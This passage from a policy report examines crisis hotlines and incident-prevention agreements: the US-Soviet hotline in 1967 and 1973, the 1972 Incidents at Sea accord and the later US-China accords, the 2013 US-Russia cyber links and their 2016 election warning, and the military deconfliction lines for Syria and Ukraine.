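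Late on 26 October Brezhnev used the hotline again. He made no further threats, asked Nixon to honour his promises, and expressed surprise at the alert. Nixon replied at 1 a.m. and again seven hours later, when he could report that Israel had let a supply convoy through to the Third Army. The ceasefire had largely taken hold before this exchange, so the hotline played only a small part in ending the crisis.

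### Whether using the line creates trust

If other channels were as fast, a leader needed another reason to use the hotline, and his rival needed a reason to believe the messages sent over it. In their 2020 article, Simon and Simon find both reasons in what they call altercasting, which means changing one's own role to draw the other person into a matching one. A leader who writes over the hotline acts as if he trusts his rival, which invites the rival to do the same. They don't have to like each other, and the trust lasts no longer than the crisis. Simon and Simon expect altercasting to occur when both leaders see the event as a crisis, their messages stay private, and they have trouble trusting each other by ordinary means.

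The evidence is largely in the wording of the messages. In a letter of 27 May 1967, Kosygin blamed Johnson in advance for anything Israel might do. On 5 June he instead invoked "the duty of all great powers" to stop the fighting, and Johnson echoed the phrase in his reply. In 1973, when the leaders already trusted each other, they ignored the hotline for more than two weeks and used it only when that trust began to fail. The 1973 pattern is more persuasive, because an explanation based on speed would not predict it.

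A simpler explanation for the change in Kosygin's tone is that a war had started between the letter and the hotline message, his allies were losing it, and he needed Johnson's help. If the hotline put him in the role of a trusting partner, he did not act like one on 10 June. In work published three years earlier, the same two writers had concluded that Moscow saw the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, with no special significance. Kosygin seemed to confirm this shortly after the war, when he turned down Johnson's idea of yearly summits, saying Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

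Simon and Simon acknowledge other weaknesses. The two crises they studied both ended well, so they can't show what happens when altercasting fails, and few Soviet documents were available. They also hold that real and pretended trust have the same effects on behaviour. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since leaders who cooperate purely out of self-interest would behave much the same way.

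### A war scare and a stray missile

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its commanders rehearsed using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack, although historians dispute how senior those officials were. Neither side is known to have used the hotline at the time.

The silence is understandable on both sides. American leaders could hardly calm a fear they did not know about. A Soviet leader who suspected a surprise attack had little reason to believe a denial, and asking would have shown that Moscow was on its guard. A one-sided fear may be the hardest kind to ease through a hotline, because the side that could offer reassurance sees no reason to call.

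On 28 December 1984 a Soviet missile went astray and came down in Finland. By one account, it had seemed to be heading for Hamburg, and Moscow used the hotline to tell Washington that the launch was a mistake. Ball included this account in a 1991 article on the hotline, but he seems to have relied on a British tabloid report, and there is little other evidence that anyone sent such a message. Better evidence would make this a valuable case, because an accidental launch, like India's into Pakistan in 2022, is the sort of event for which people most want a hotline.

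The table applies the four test questions to these episodes, with the 1967 war divided into stages.

| Episode | Did both see danger? | Did both expect talking to help? | Did they use the line? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May–4 June 1967 | Yes | Washington did; Moscow apparently did not | No | War began on 5 June |
| 5–7 June 1967 | Yes | Probably, though Moscow's first message may have been a play for time | Yes | Ceasefire resolutions that Israel did not at first obey |
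| The Liberty, 8 June 1967 | Washington did; Moscow learned of the event from the message | Yes, to judge by Kosygin's earlier messages | Yes | No clash; Kosygin reassured Egypt |
| 10 June 1967 | Yes | Yes, though Moscow also made a threat | Yes | The fighting stopped that day |
| October 1973 | Yes | Yes, with less confidence after 23 October | Yes, for 8 of 30 messages | An American alert, set off by a letter, then a ceasefire |
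| Able Archer, 1983 | Moscow perhaps; Washington apparently not | Unknown | No known use | The exercise ended without a clash |
| Stray missile, 1984 | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps | The missile fell in Finland; no clash |

The nine silent days in 1967 are strong evidence that agreeing about a danger is not enough to start a conversation. The 1983 row fits the workshop's first condition only weakly, because nobody outside the Soviet leadership can be sure how frightened those leaders were. No row shows the line working when one side plainly thought talking was useless.

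### Why success is hard to measure

Neither government has published a full list of the times it used the line. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes during the Cold War. When they wrote in 2017, scholars had ready access to the messages from only one, the 1967 war. Some uses had nothing to do with preventing a war. President Carter used the hotline in March 1977 to try to advance arms-control talks, and President Obama reportedly used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

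Early public accounts could be very inaccurate. JTA's *‘reader’s Digest’ Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968) reported that a July 1968 *Reader's Digest* article, based on interviews with participants, described a "war of nerves" in which the leaders had used the line five times. The declassified record contains 20 messages, most of them much less dramatic. Other episodes may look just as different when their files are opened, in ways that are hard to predict. Officials may prefer to release records of their successes, but they may also withhold messages about the most sensitive accidents.

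Even a complete list would not show what would have happened without the hotline. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* calls it "an essential brake on the erosion of relations", but an improvement in relations can produce both a hotline and a calmer world. A treaty banning most nuclear tests was also signed in the summer of 1963, and fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably led to both agreements. The hotline can also look less effective than it is. Leaders tend to use it when things are going badly, so the crises in which they use it may look worse than those in which they don't, even if every message helps.

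There are also too few cases for the peaceful record to prove much. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the 11 known episodes carried a 2% chance of war without the hotline and a 1% chance with it. The chance of avoiding war in all 11 would then be about 80% without the hotline and 90% with it. A peaceful record would therefore be very likely whether the hotline halved the risk or did nothing.

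Ruhl suggests using war games to test the hotline's effect. Researchers could randomly assign players to a simulated nuclear crisis with a working hotline or one in which the hotline has failed, and repeat the game many times. A game with 100 to 200 participants might cost $25,000 to $50,000, so a large series would be affordable. Players who know that nobody will die may take risks that a president would not, but the games would at least provide a comparison that the historical record can't.

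## Rules for encounters at sea, with the Soviet Union and with China

Leaders use a hotline after something has gone wrong. Naval rules are meant to prevent incidents by setting out how captains and pilots should behave near a rival's forces. The United States agreed on such rules with the Soviet Union in 1972 and with China in 1998 and 2014. The texts are similar, but the rules agreed with the Soviet Union have the better record.

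### The collisions and the 1972 agreement

From the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy operated in every ocean and often got in the way of American carriers. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called the encounters between the two navies a "running game of chicken". In a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), the naval historian David Winkler describes Soviet crews aiming weapons, firing flares and blinding American ships with searchlights. The Americans also harassed the Soviets. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who led the Soviet Navy, complained about low-flying American jets and warplanes that shadowed Soviet cargo ships.

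On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer collided with the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan, and a second Soviet destroyer hit the same ship the next day. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, wanted the government to consider letting American ships open fire when challenged in this way. The Johnson administration instead proposed talks in April 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970.

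Winkler thinks the Soviets changed their minds for several reasons. A senior Soviet captain gave one at a reception in Leningrad in 1971, while excusing a nervous young commander to an American delegate. The navy had grown so fast, he said, that it had put officers in their early thirties in charge of missile cruisers, and some of them might lack the maturity or the shiphandling skill. The Soviet merchant fleet had also become the sixth largest in the world, and Western navies could easily have targeted it. An agreement would raise the Soviet Navy's standing at home and oblige the Americans to treat it as an equal. Neither side wanted to lose valuable ships or start a war by accident. Both navies thought collisions worth preventing, but for rather different reasons.

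Gorshkov and the US Navy secretary, John Warner, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. These are its main rules, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises them:

- Ships must avoid collisions, keep out of the other side's formations and use accepted international signals when manoeuvring close together.
- Ships that are watching the other side must stay far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it.
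- Nobody may simulate an attack, launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with the greatest caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A protocol in 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

The agreement sets no minimum distance between ships. The Soviet delegation wanted one, but the Americans refused, partly because it would have hindered their intelligence gathering and partly because it might have set a precedent for negotiations on the law of the sea. Soviet officers raised the matter again at later meetings, without success. The agreement has lasted for more than half a century without the two navies agreeing on how close their ships may come.

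Complaints go through naval attachés, and delegations from the two navies meet every year to review the past year's incidents. During the Cold War they kept these meetings quiet. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Safety at Sea*, also by Winkler, the US Navy staff had a stamp for the documents that read "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him, which the admiral probably would not have done in public.

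### Whether the agreement reduced incidents

Sean Lynn-Jones, an American scholar, called his 1985 article on the agreement *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Navy Secretary John Lehman said the same year that incidents had become far rarer than before the agreement. Most historians who have studied the subject agree, but good numbers are scarce. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, notes that Winkler's history lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, or about seven a year up to 2016, where the book ends. But the list combines Chinese incidents with Soviet and Russian ones, and because it starts in 1972, it cannot show how far the number fell.

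The fall may have had other causes, since relations between the superpowers were already improving in 1972 and the young Soviet captains were bound to gain experience. But better relations can't explain how the two forces behaved in the 1980s. Relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, yet Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at Sea*, finds that the forces continued to behave professionally, with small exceptions. It also finds that the navy-to-navy channel changed behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did.

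The most convincing evidence is that particular complaints led to particular changes. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes Lehman's account from 1983. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans changed how their aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers after Soviet officers objected. Later in 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet ships tried to interfere with the American salvage operation. They stopped when the Americans told them to "cut it out", a faster change than experience and goodwill usually produce.

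The Americans nearly broke the pattern of regular meetings. In April 1980, the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the United States counted six violations of the agreement in about a week, followed by two more incidents. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued that it made little sense to postpone the review over violations, since it was the place to complain about them. The delegation went to Moscow but skipped the more lavish entertainment. Its hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1985 the United States did postpone a review, by six months, after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany.

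### The agreements with China

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 borrowed much from the 1972 text, including regular meetings whose contents are confidential. The American negotiators avoided the words "incidents at sea" because they did not want to suggest another Cold War. They also left out the ship-to-ship signals. A regional code endorsed by 21 Pacific navies in April 2014 filled that gap.

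Later in 2014 the two defence ministries signed two memoranda. In one, they agreed to notify each other of major military activities. The other set rules for encounters in the air and at sea, and repeated the 1972 ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns, fire-control radars or torpedo tubes. In 2015 they added an annex on encounters between aircraft. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), neither memorandum is binding.

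The meetings have been much easier to interrupt than the Soviet ones. They stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed 20 months later, in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The Soviet meetings were interrupted for six months in 1985. The United States and China have since met twice a year, most recently in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, where they agreed on topics for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). The U.S. Department of War says in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) that China uses defence contacts to punish or reward the United States and does not regard them as valuable in themselves.

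Most of the suspension fell within a period of frequent risky encounters in the air. Between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, the United States recorded over 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of its aircraft, more than in the whole previous decade, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023). The yearly rate had therefore risen more than fivefold. In a briefing reported by the 315th Airlift Wing, Ely Ratner, then the assistant defence secretary for the region, said the count included reckless manoeuvres, approaches that were too fast or too close, and the release of flares or of chaff, the material aircraft drop to confuse radar. With allied aircraft included, the total was nearly 300.

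These are American judgements about what is risky. The total also excludes safe encounters and doesn't account for any increase in American missions, so the fivefold rise may overstate the change in Chinese pilots' behaviour.

China describes the same sort of encounter differently. After talks in Hawaii in May 2026, its navy said that it opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China" and any action that used freedom of navigation as a pretext for undermining Chinese sovereignty, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026). The Pentagon objects to how Chinese pilots fly, while the Chinese navy objects to the presence of the American aircraft. But the navy also said that communication helps frontline troops avoid misperception and miscalculation, so Beijing does not deny that accidents are a danger.

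In the U.S. Department of Defense's *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS* (2024), Ratner said that risky intercepts of American aircraft had fallen substantially by December 2024, although China was still putting heavy pressure on American allies. He attributed the fall to American publicity about the intercepts and to senior-level diplomacy.

### Agreeing on the danger and agreeing on the right to be there

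The usual explanation for the difference is that the Americans and Soviets both wanted to sail wherever they liked, so they only had to agree on how to behave when they met. *Safety at Sea* argues that the Americans mainly want their crews to be safe in international waters, while China also wants to keep foreign forces out of its home waters. International law gives a coastal state rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles out, and China maintains that its rights there go beyond economic ones. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes a new accord with Beijing, likewise emphasises that the Soviet fleet was global. Freeman and McFarland report that experts believe Beijing sees codes of conduct as legitimising the operations it is trying to prevent. This is the same emboldening effect already described for hotlines.

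The Soviet Union was less relaxed than this argument suggests, though much of the argument holds. Winkler's 1996 paper, drawing on Lynn-Jones, notes that Soviet ships harassed Western vessels in the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Sea of Japan to show displeasure at their presence. In February 1988 two American warships entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of innocent passage, meaning passage that does not threaten the coastal state. Two Soviet warships rammed them, one of them after warning by radio that it was authorised to strike.

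Russia's record is similar. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* describes Russian aircraft making low passes over American destroyers in the Baltic and Black seas in 2016 and 2017, and a fighter coming within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. The 1972 agreement was still in force. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, called such episodes rare hiccups, but they too happened close to Russia.

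| Where and when | Did both see danger in an accident? | Did both accept the other's presence? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean, from 1972 | Yes | Yes | Fewer incidents; complaints changed behaviour |
| Black Sea, 1988 | Probably | No, Moscow objected | Two deliberate rammings |
| Near China, autumn 2021 to autumn 2023 | Probably | No, Beijing objected | Over 180 risky intercepts |
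| Near China, by December 2024 | Probably | No, Beijing still objected | A substantial decline for American aircraft |

Much of the apparent difference between the Soviet Union and China therefore comes from where the ships and aircraft met. Both superpowers were visitors in the Mediterranean, whereas only the Americans are visitors off the Chinese coast. The Black Sea is the fairer comparison for the South China Sea, and the Soviet record looks much worse there than in the Mediterranean.

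Distance from the coast overlaps with the argument about presence, since governments object to foreign forces in large part because they are close. The Soviet Union had ships far from home that could benefit from American restraint. China increasingly has them too, and in October 2024 its coast guard patrolled the Bering Sea with Russia's, near Alaska. If the 1972 rules worked because both sides were exposed, Beijing should become keener on such rules as its forces travel further.

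Unequal strength is a less convincing explanation. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and so cannot be as open. But the naval balance around 1970 also heavily favoured the West. In 1969 the British defence minister boasted that Soviet warships would be sunk within minutes in a general war. A former American naval attaché in Moscow thought this weakness was one reason the Soviet Navy wanted an agreement, which would bring it the credibility that harassment had not.

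Another possibility is that many of the Chinese intercepts were deliberate. Admiral Samuel Paparo, quoted in *Safety at Sea*, believed that Chinese forces had been "directed to be more aggressive". Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, note a long-running debate about whether such behaviour reflects poor discipline or a deliberate strategy. If pilots are following orders, rules meant to prevent accidents can do little to stop them.

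The later decline fits Paparo's view fairly well, because a government that can order its pilots to act aggressively can also order them to ease off. It also counts against the idea that the two sides must settle who has a right to be there before encounters can become safer, since Chinese pilots took fewer risks around American aircraft while Beijing still objected to the American presence. But this kind of safety depends on the leaders' mood, and the next quarrel over Taiwan could end it.

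### An agreement for autonomous craft

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 one. It would cover military systems that operate without direct human control, especially in the air and at sea. It would try to prevent these systems from causing accidental escalation and reduce doubt about whether a person had intended what a machine did.

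The model would need some changes. Under the 1972 rules, pilots are to be cautious and prudent, an instruction software can't apply until someone expresses it in numbers. That would reopen the old argument about whether to set fixed distances. *Revisit Incidents at Sea* suggests accepting them for intercepts by aircraft, since radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure and forces no longer have to come close to watch each other.

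Annual reviews might work well for uncrewed craft, because one software update can correct a whole fleet. But to discuss a fault honestly, a navy might have to reveal how its craft make decisions, which a rival could exploit. The agreement would also have to cover interference short of a collision. In 2016 the crew of a Chinese ship seized an American uncrewed underwater vehicle, acknowledged the Americans' radio requests to return it, and then ignored them.

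No governments appear to have adopted such an agreement. The Chinese navy's statement on the November 2026 talks, as Xinhua reported it, covers safety in the air and at sea but does not mention autonomous craft.

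## American and Russian lines for cyber incidents, Syria and Ukraine

Between 2013 and 2022 the United States and Russia set up three more channels, one for cyber incidents and two to keep their forces from clashing in Syria and near Ukraine. The Syria line has the best record of the three, although the two governments backed opposite sides in that war.

### The cyber links of 2013

Obama and Putin announced the cyber arrangement on 17 June 2013, at a summit in Northern Ireland. It had three links, as the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the deal explains:

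- Computer emergency teams in both countries would regularly exchange technical information about malware that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had agreed on in 1987, would carry formal inquiries about incidents "of national concern". Staff at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry were on duty around the clock.
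- A secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, in case a cyber incident turned into a crisis. It would run over the existing leaders' hotline system.

A joint working group to study new threats first met that November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. But Washington suspended the commission after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

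The risk reduction centers were an obvious choice for cyber messages because they already had staff, secure email and a routine. According to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), their ordinary messages include inspection notices, data on strategic weapons and advance notice of major exercises. In these messages, a government reports on its own forces, and the other side can often check the report. In a cyber inquiry, one government asks the other to account for something it may have done in secret.

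The two governments also meant different things by a cyber threat. American officials mostly meant break-ins to networks and damage to the data on them. Russian officials preferred the term "information security", which also covers what people say over the networks. In 2009 Russia, China and four Central Asian states had signed an agreement that counted the spread of information harmful to a country's political system or culture as a threat. American officials disliked such definitions because a government could use them to justify censorship.

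*Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) refers to threats "to or in the use of" information technology. "To" fits the American concern with break-ins, while "in the use of" is broad enough to include propaganda. The wording may have made the statement easier to sign, but it didn't settle which events justified sending a message.

### The message of October 2016

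The Russian operation against the 2016 American election involved both kinds of threat. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and passed them on for publication, while other Russians ran fake social media accounts.

The Senate Intelligence Committee (2020), in the third volume of its report on the interference, found that American officials first took the break-in for ordinary spying. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and therefore the American official on the new voice line, thought it was a matter for the FBI and the campaigns. Hardly anyone in the administration had considered that Russia might publish what it stole, a danger closer to the Russian idea of a threat than to the American one.

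By late October Washington had warned Moscow several times through other channels. The CIA director, John Brennan, raised the matter by phone with the head of Russia's security service on 4 August, and Obama confronted Putin in China on 5 September. On 7 October the national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written message from Obama that threatened severe economic consequences. Putin denied everything and accused the United States of interfering in Russian elections and stirring up revolutions. Both governments therefore saw foreign political interference as a danger, but each accused the other of it.

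On 31 October the administration used the cyber arrangement to send Russia a warning, apparently for the first time. The message went by email through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, although some accounts say it went over the leaders' hotline. In a passage quoted by NBC Philadelphia, the administration wrote, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." It added that the United States would hold Russia to those standards. The message also mentioned the scanning of state election systems, and the Americans sent technical details of the malicious activity.

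Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it. The Senate Intelligence Committee knew of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, and only three were substantive.

Officials also gave different accounts of what the choice of channel meant. One official told the press that using it "was part of the messaging", according to Lawfare. Rice told the Senate committee that she did not consider it an escalation, and that it answered a frequent Russian complaint that Washington wasn't using the standard official channels. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called it "an ordinary communication line", a claim VOA rated false, and did not acknowledge any alarm Washington may have meant to convey by using it.

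The effect of the warning is hard to establish. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the activity "seemed to have curtailed", as CyberScoop reported that November. Rice and other officials also thought the warnings had discouraged Russia from doing worse. But it later emerged that Russian military intelligence had probed county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida in October. Days before the vote it sent more than 100 emails carrying malware to election officials and organisations in Florida. The Senate committee concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" Russian activity. Some officials believed Moscow had held back from altering votes, but it may never have planned to.

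Shoker and colleagues cite a news report on this episode as an example of how hotlines clarify red lines. The October message, at least, is a poor example. A senior intelligence official told NBC that it was "muddled" because it drew no bright line and named no consequences. It also warned about a deliberate operation, whereas the link existed to prevent misunderstandings, and Moscow knew what its own intelligence officers were doing.

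### Attribution and denial

A government must decide whom to call before it can ask for an explanation. Satellites and radar can usually show where a missile came from, but a cyberattack is harder to trace because the intruder can route it through computers in other countries or make it look like the work of criminals. Even a government that identifies the culprit may have to reveal secret sources to prove it.

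The 2016 break-in became public on 14 June, but Washington didn't publicly blame Russia until 7 October. Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, recalled that as of 1 October the administration still hadn't decided to do so. Officials delayed partly because of technical uncertainty, but they also feared seeming to favour a candidate, damaging public confidence in the vote and provoking Moscow to do more. Washington sent its message over the cyber line 139 days after the break-in became public, whereas President Lyndon Johnson wrote to Kosygin on the same day that Israel attacked the Liberty in 1967.

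An answer may also tell the caller very little. Suppose that a government thinks there is a probability q that its rival ordered an intrusion. A guilty rival would admit it with probability a, and an innocent one would always deny it. After a denial, the probability that the rival is guilty is

q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)]

Suppose the caller initially puts the probability that the rival is guilty, q, at 0.6. If a guilty rival would never confess, a denial leaves that probability unchanged. If a guilty rival would confess half the time, a denial lowers it to about 0.43. An innocent government can therefore clear itself over a hotline only if guilty ones sometimes confess. These figures are invented, but Moscow would have faced the same difficulty in 2016 if it had been telling the truth.

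A government that has lost control of a cyber operation may be unwilling to admit it, even if it needs help to contain the damage. The NotPetya malware, for example, spread from Ukraine in June 2017 to companies around the world, including some in Russia. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which denied it. Admitting that the malware had spread too far would also have meant admitting to the attack on Ukraine.

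A channel for technical incidents may work better if the caller asks the other government to fix the problem rather than admit responsibility. If the request is to shut down a particular server, the other government can comply without saying whose server it was, and the caller can check whether the traffic stops. The emergency teams' link suits this kind of request best, because it deals with malware rather than with who is to blame. Participants in the 2023 workshop saw such teams as a possible model for a body that responds to AI incidents, where it may also be unclear whether a government, a company or nobody intended what happened.

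### The Syria line

Russia began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015. American aircraft had been attacking Islamic State there for a year, and Washington wanted Russia's ally, President Bashar al-Assad, to give up power. A Russian general gave the US embassy in Baghdad about an hour's notice of the first strikes and asked that American aircraft stay out of the way, but the Americans kept flying.

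On 20 October the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety. It created a deconfliction line, a military link meant only to keep two forces in the same area from hitting each other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* says the line was created because the two forces were close together and supported different sides. Moscow wanted the text kept secret, but the Pentagon described the main points. Aircrews would fly professionally and use agreed radio frequencies, officers on the ground would have a telephone line, and a working group would handle problems. The Pentagon stressed that the two sides would not share intelligence or targets.

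Officers at an American air operations centre in Qatar spoke regularly with Russian officers in Syria. Each side could say roughly where it would be operating and complain about aircraft that came too close, without having to approve the other's war.

The procedure could still fail through ordinary mistakes. On 17 September 2016 American and allied aircraft bombed Syrian government soldiers near Deir ez-Zor, having mistaken them for Islamic State fighters. According to the American military's investigation, the Americans had told the Russians about the strike in advance but given the wrong location. When a Russian officer called to report the mistake, he chose to wait 27 minutes for his usual contact, and in that time the aircraft made 15 of their 37 strikes. The bombing stopped within minutes after he passed on the message.

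Moscow announced in April 2017 that it was suspending the memorandum, after the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in response to a chemical attack. It announced another suspension in June, after an American pilot shot down a Syrian jet. American officers said they were still talking to the Russians afterward, so the suspensions look more like public displays of anger than decisions to risk a collision.

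The April strike also shows why a government might resent such a line. The Americans used it to warn the Russians at the base before the missiles arrived, which made the strike safer for the Russians but also made it easier for Washington to attack Russia's ally. This is a mild case of the emboldening effect, and Moscow had some reason to feel that its own line had worked against its interests.

### The fight near Khasham

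The line's hardest test came on the night of 7 February 2018 at a post near Khasham, east of the Euphrates, where a few dozen American special operations troops were with Kurdish-led allies. The Americans had watched a hostile force gather for about a week and had told Russian officers over the line that these allies were there. The Russians assured the Americans that they would not attack.

About 500 men then advanced on the post with tanks and artillery. Many of them worked for Wagner, a private Russian military company with close ties to the state. American and Russian officers stayed in contact before, during and after the fight. That April, Jim Mattis, the US defence secretary, told senators that the Russian command in Syria had said the men were not theirs, and that he had then ordered the force "annihilated". American aircraft and artillery attacked it for hours. No Americans died,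 and the Americans first estimated that they had killed about 100 men.

The Russian defence ministry said that none of its servicemen had been involved. The foreign ministry later acknowledged that five Russian citizens might have died, and then that several dozen people from Russia and neighbouring countries had been killed or wounded. Independent estimates of the Russian dead vary widely. The statement that the men weren't Russian soldiers may have been true in a narrow legal sense. It isn't publicly known how much the officers on the telephone knew about the men.

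The line did not prevent the attack. It may have helped to keep the fight from spreading, partly because Moscow denied having sent the attackers. The Americans could fire without believing that they were attacking the Russian army, and Moscow didn't have to avenge soldiers it had disowned. Participants in the 2023 workshop wanted hotlines to establish who was responsible for an attack, but at Khasham it was probably safer that nobody pressed the question very far.

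This denial was also more useful to the Americans than the one about the election. If Moscow had said the men were its own, the Americans might have held their fire or given them time to withdraw. By disowning the men, Moscow gave up that protection. A government that denies a computer intrusion gives up very little, so the other side learns less from the denial.

The Syria line is strong evidence that a hotline doesn't require common values. The two governments disagreed about Assad, about who counted as a terrorist and about whether American troops had any right to be in Syria. But both feared that American and Russian pilots or soldiers would kill each other and that the fighting would grow. The workshop's second condition also held in a limited form, because officers on both sides thought that a call about an aircraft's position could prevent a collision, even if they didn't think talking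 would improve anything else.

Fear of war alone doesn't explain why the Syria line worked, since the two governments had feared war with each other in many crises in which they hardly spoke. Officers also used the line for daily business, on quiet days as well as bad ones, which kept each call from becoming a political event. They discussed aircraft that both sides could see on radar, so a false statement about a position might be exposed within hours.

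### The line on Ukraine

Washington and Moscow set up their next line within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Russians responded to a Pentagon request, and on 1 March a telephone link opened between the US European Command in Germany and Russia's National Defence Management Centre. According to TIME, it was meant to stop the two countries' pilots or warships from firing on each other by mistake. A senior American official told Defense One, in *US, Russia Agree to Deconfliction Hotline As Putin’s Attack On Ukraine Escalates* (2022), that it was meant to prevent miscalculation, military incidents and escalation. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that staff officers manned the American end and that the Russians picked up when the officers tested it.

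By late November 2022 the two sides had used the line only once apart from tests, according to Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*. The Americans called to express concern about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. The call went beyond the line's original purpose, since no American troops were fighting there. The Russian reply is not public.

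Neither side used the line on 15 November 2022, when a missile landed in Poland and killed two people, according to The National's *US and Russia have used 'deconfliction' line once so far* (2022). The strike could have been mistaken for a Russian attack on a NATO member, but Poland and NATO soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. They didn't need to ask Moscow, because a Russian denial would have added little to what they could learn from their own radar.

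In March 2023 the American military lost a drone over the Black Sea. It said two Russian fighters had dumped fuel on the drone and that one had then struck its propeller. Moscow said the drone had crashed after a sharp manoeuvre and blamed it for entering a zone that Russia had closed to flights, according to India TV's *Nearly after four years, US, Russia agree to reestablish military dialogue*. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. The Pentagon released video from the drone that showed a fighter dumping fuel, a kind of evidence that victims of hacking rarely have.

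| Episode | Did both see danger? | Did both expect talking to help? | Did they use the channel? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deir ez-Zor strike, September 2016 | Moscow did; Washington learned of the mistake from the call | Yes | Yes, after a 27-minute wait | The bombing stopped |
| Election interference, October 2016 | Washington did; Moscow denied its part | Washington had some hope; Moscow's view is unknown | Yes, for eight messages | A denial; some Russian activity continued |
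| Khasham, February 2018 | Yes, in a direct clash | Yes | Yes, throughout | Many attackers died; the fight did not spread |
| Call about infrastructure, 2022 | Washington did; Moscow's view is unknown | Washington did; Moscow's view is unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Missile in Poland, November 2022 | Probably | Unknown | No | The allies traced the missile themselves |

No later call on the 2022 line is publicly known. The small number of calls may reflect little need for the line rather than a fault in it, since American forces stayed out of Ukraine and there were far fewer chances of a collision than in Syria.

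In February 2026 the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had stopped in late 2021. By August it was unclear whether they had used the new channel, according to Digi24's *NATO şi Moscova riscă un război accidental în lipsa dialogului*, which draws on reporting by Politico. NATO's military headquarters said that its commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, was willing to talk to Russia's chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, but wouldn't say whether they had spoken. Washington evidently preferred to warn Russia against a deliberate attack in person rather than by telephone. The CIA director flew to Moscow that same week and reportedly warned Russian officials against escalating the conflict with NATO allies, especially the Baltic states.

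Alexander Grushko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in October that an emergency channel with NATO existed and that Russia used it when necessary, according to Kommersant's *МИД России* (2026). Jared Kushner, a US presidential envoy, evidently wants a more reliable link. In November he called for emergency hotlines between Russia, NATO and Europe after the war, and for communication that nobody could break off, according to Kommersant's *Кушнер назвал необходимыми горячие линии между Россией и НАТО* (2026).

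The two sides describe the present danger differently. Russia's ambassador to Norway, Nikolai Korchunov, told Politico that the risk of a military conflict had grown significantly. Grynkewich said in November that he did not think a conflict was inevitable or close, according to Kazakov's *Гринкевич призвал сохранять каналы связи для предотвращения недопонимания с РФ* (2026). Both men still want the military channels kept open, although telling a reporter so is easier than using them.

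## India's military lines with Pakistan and China

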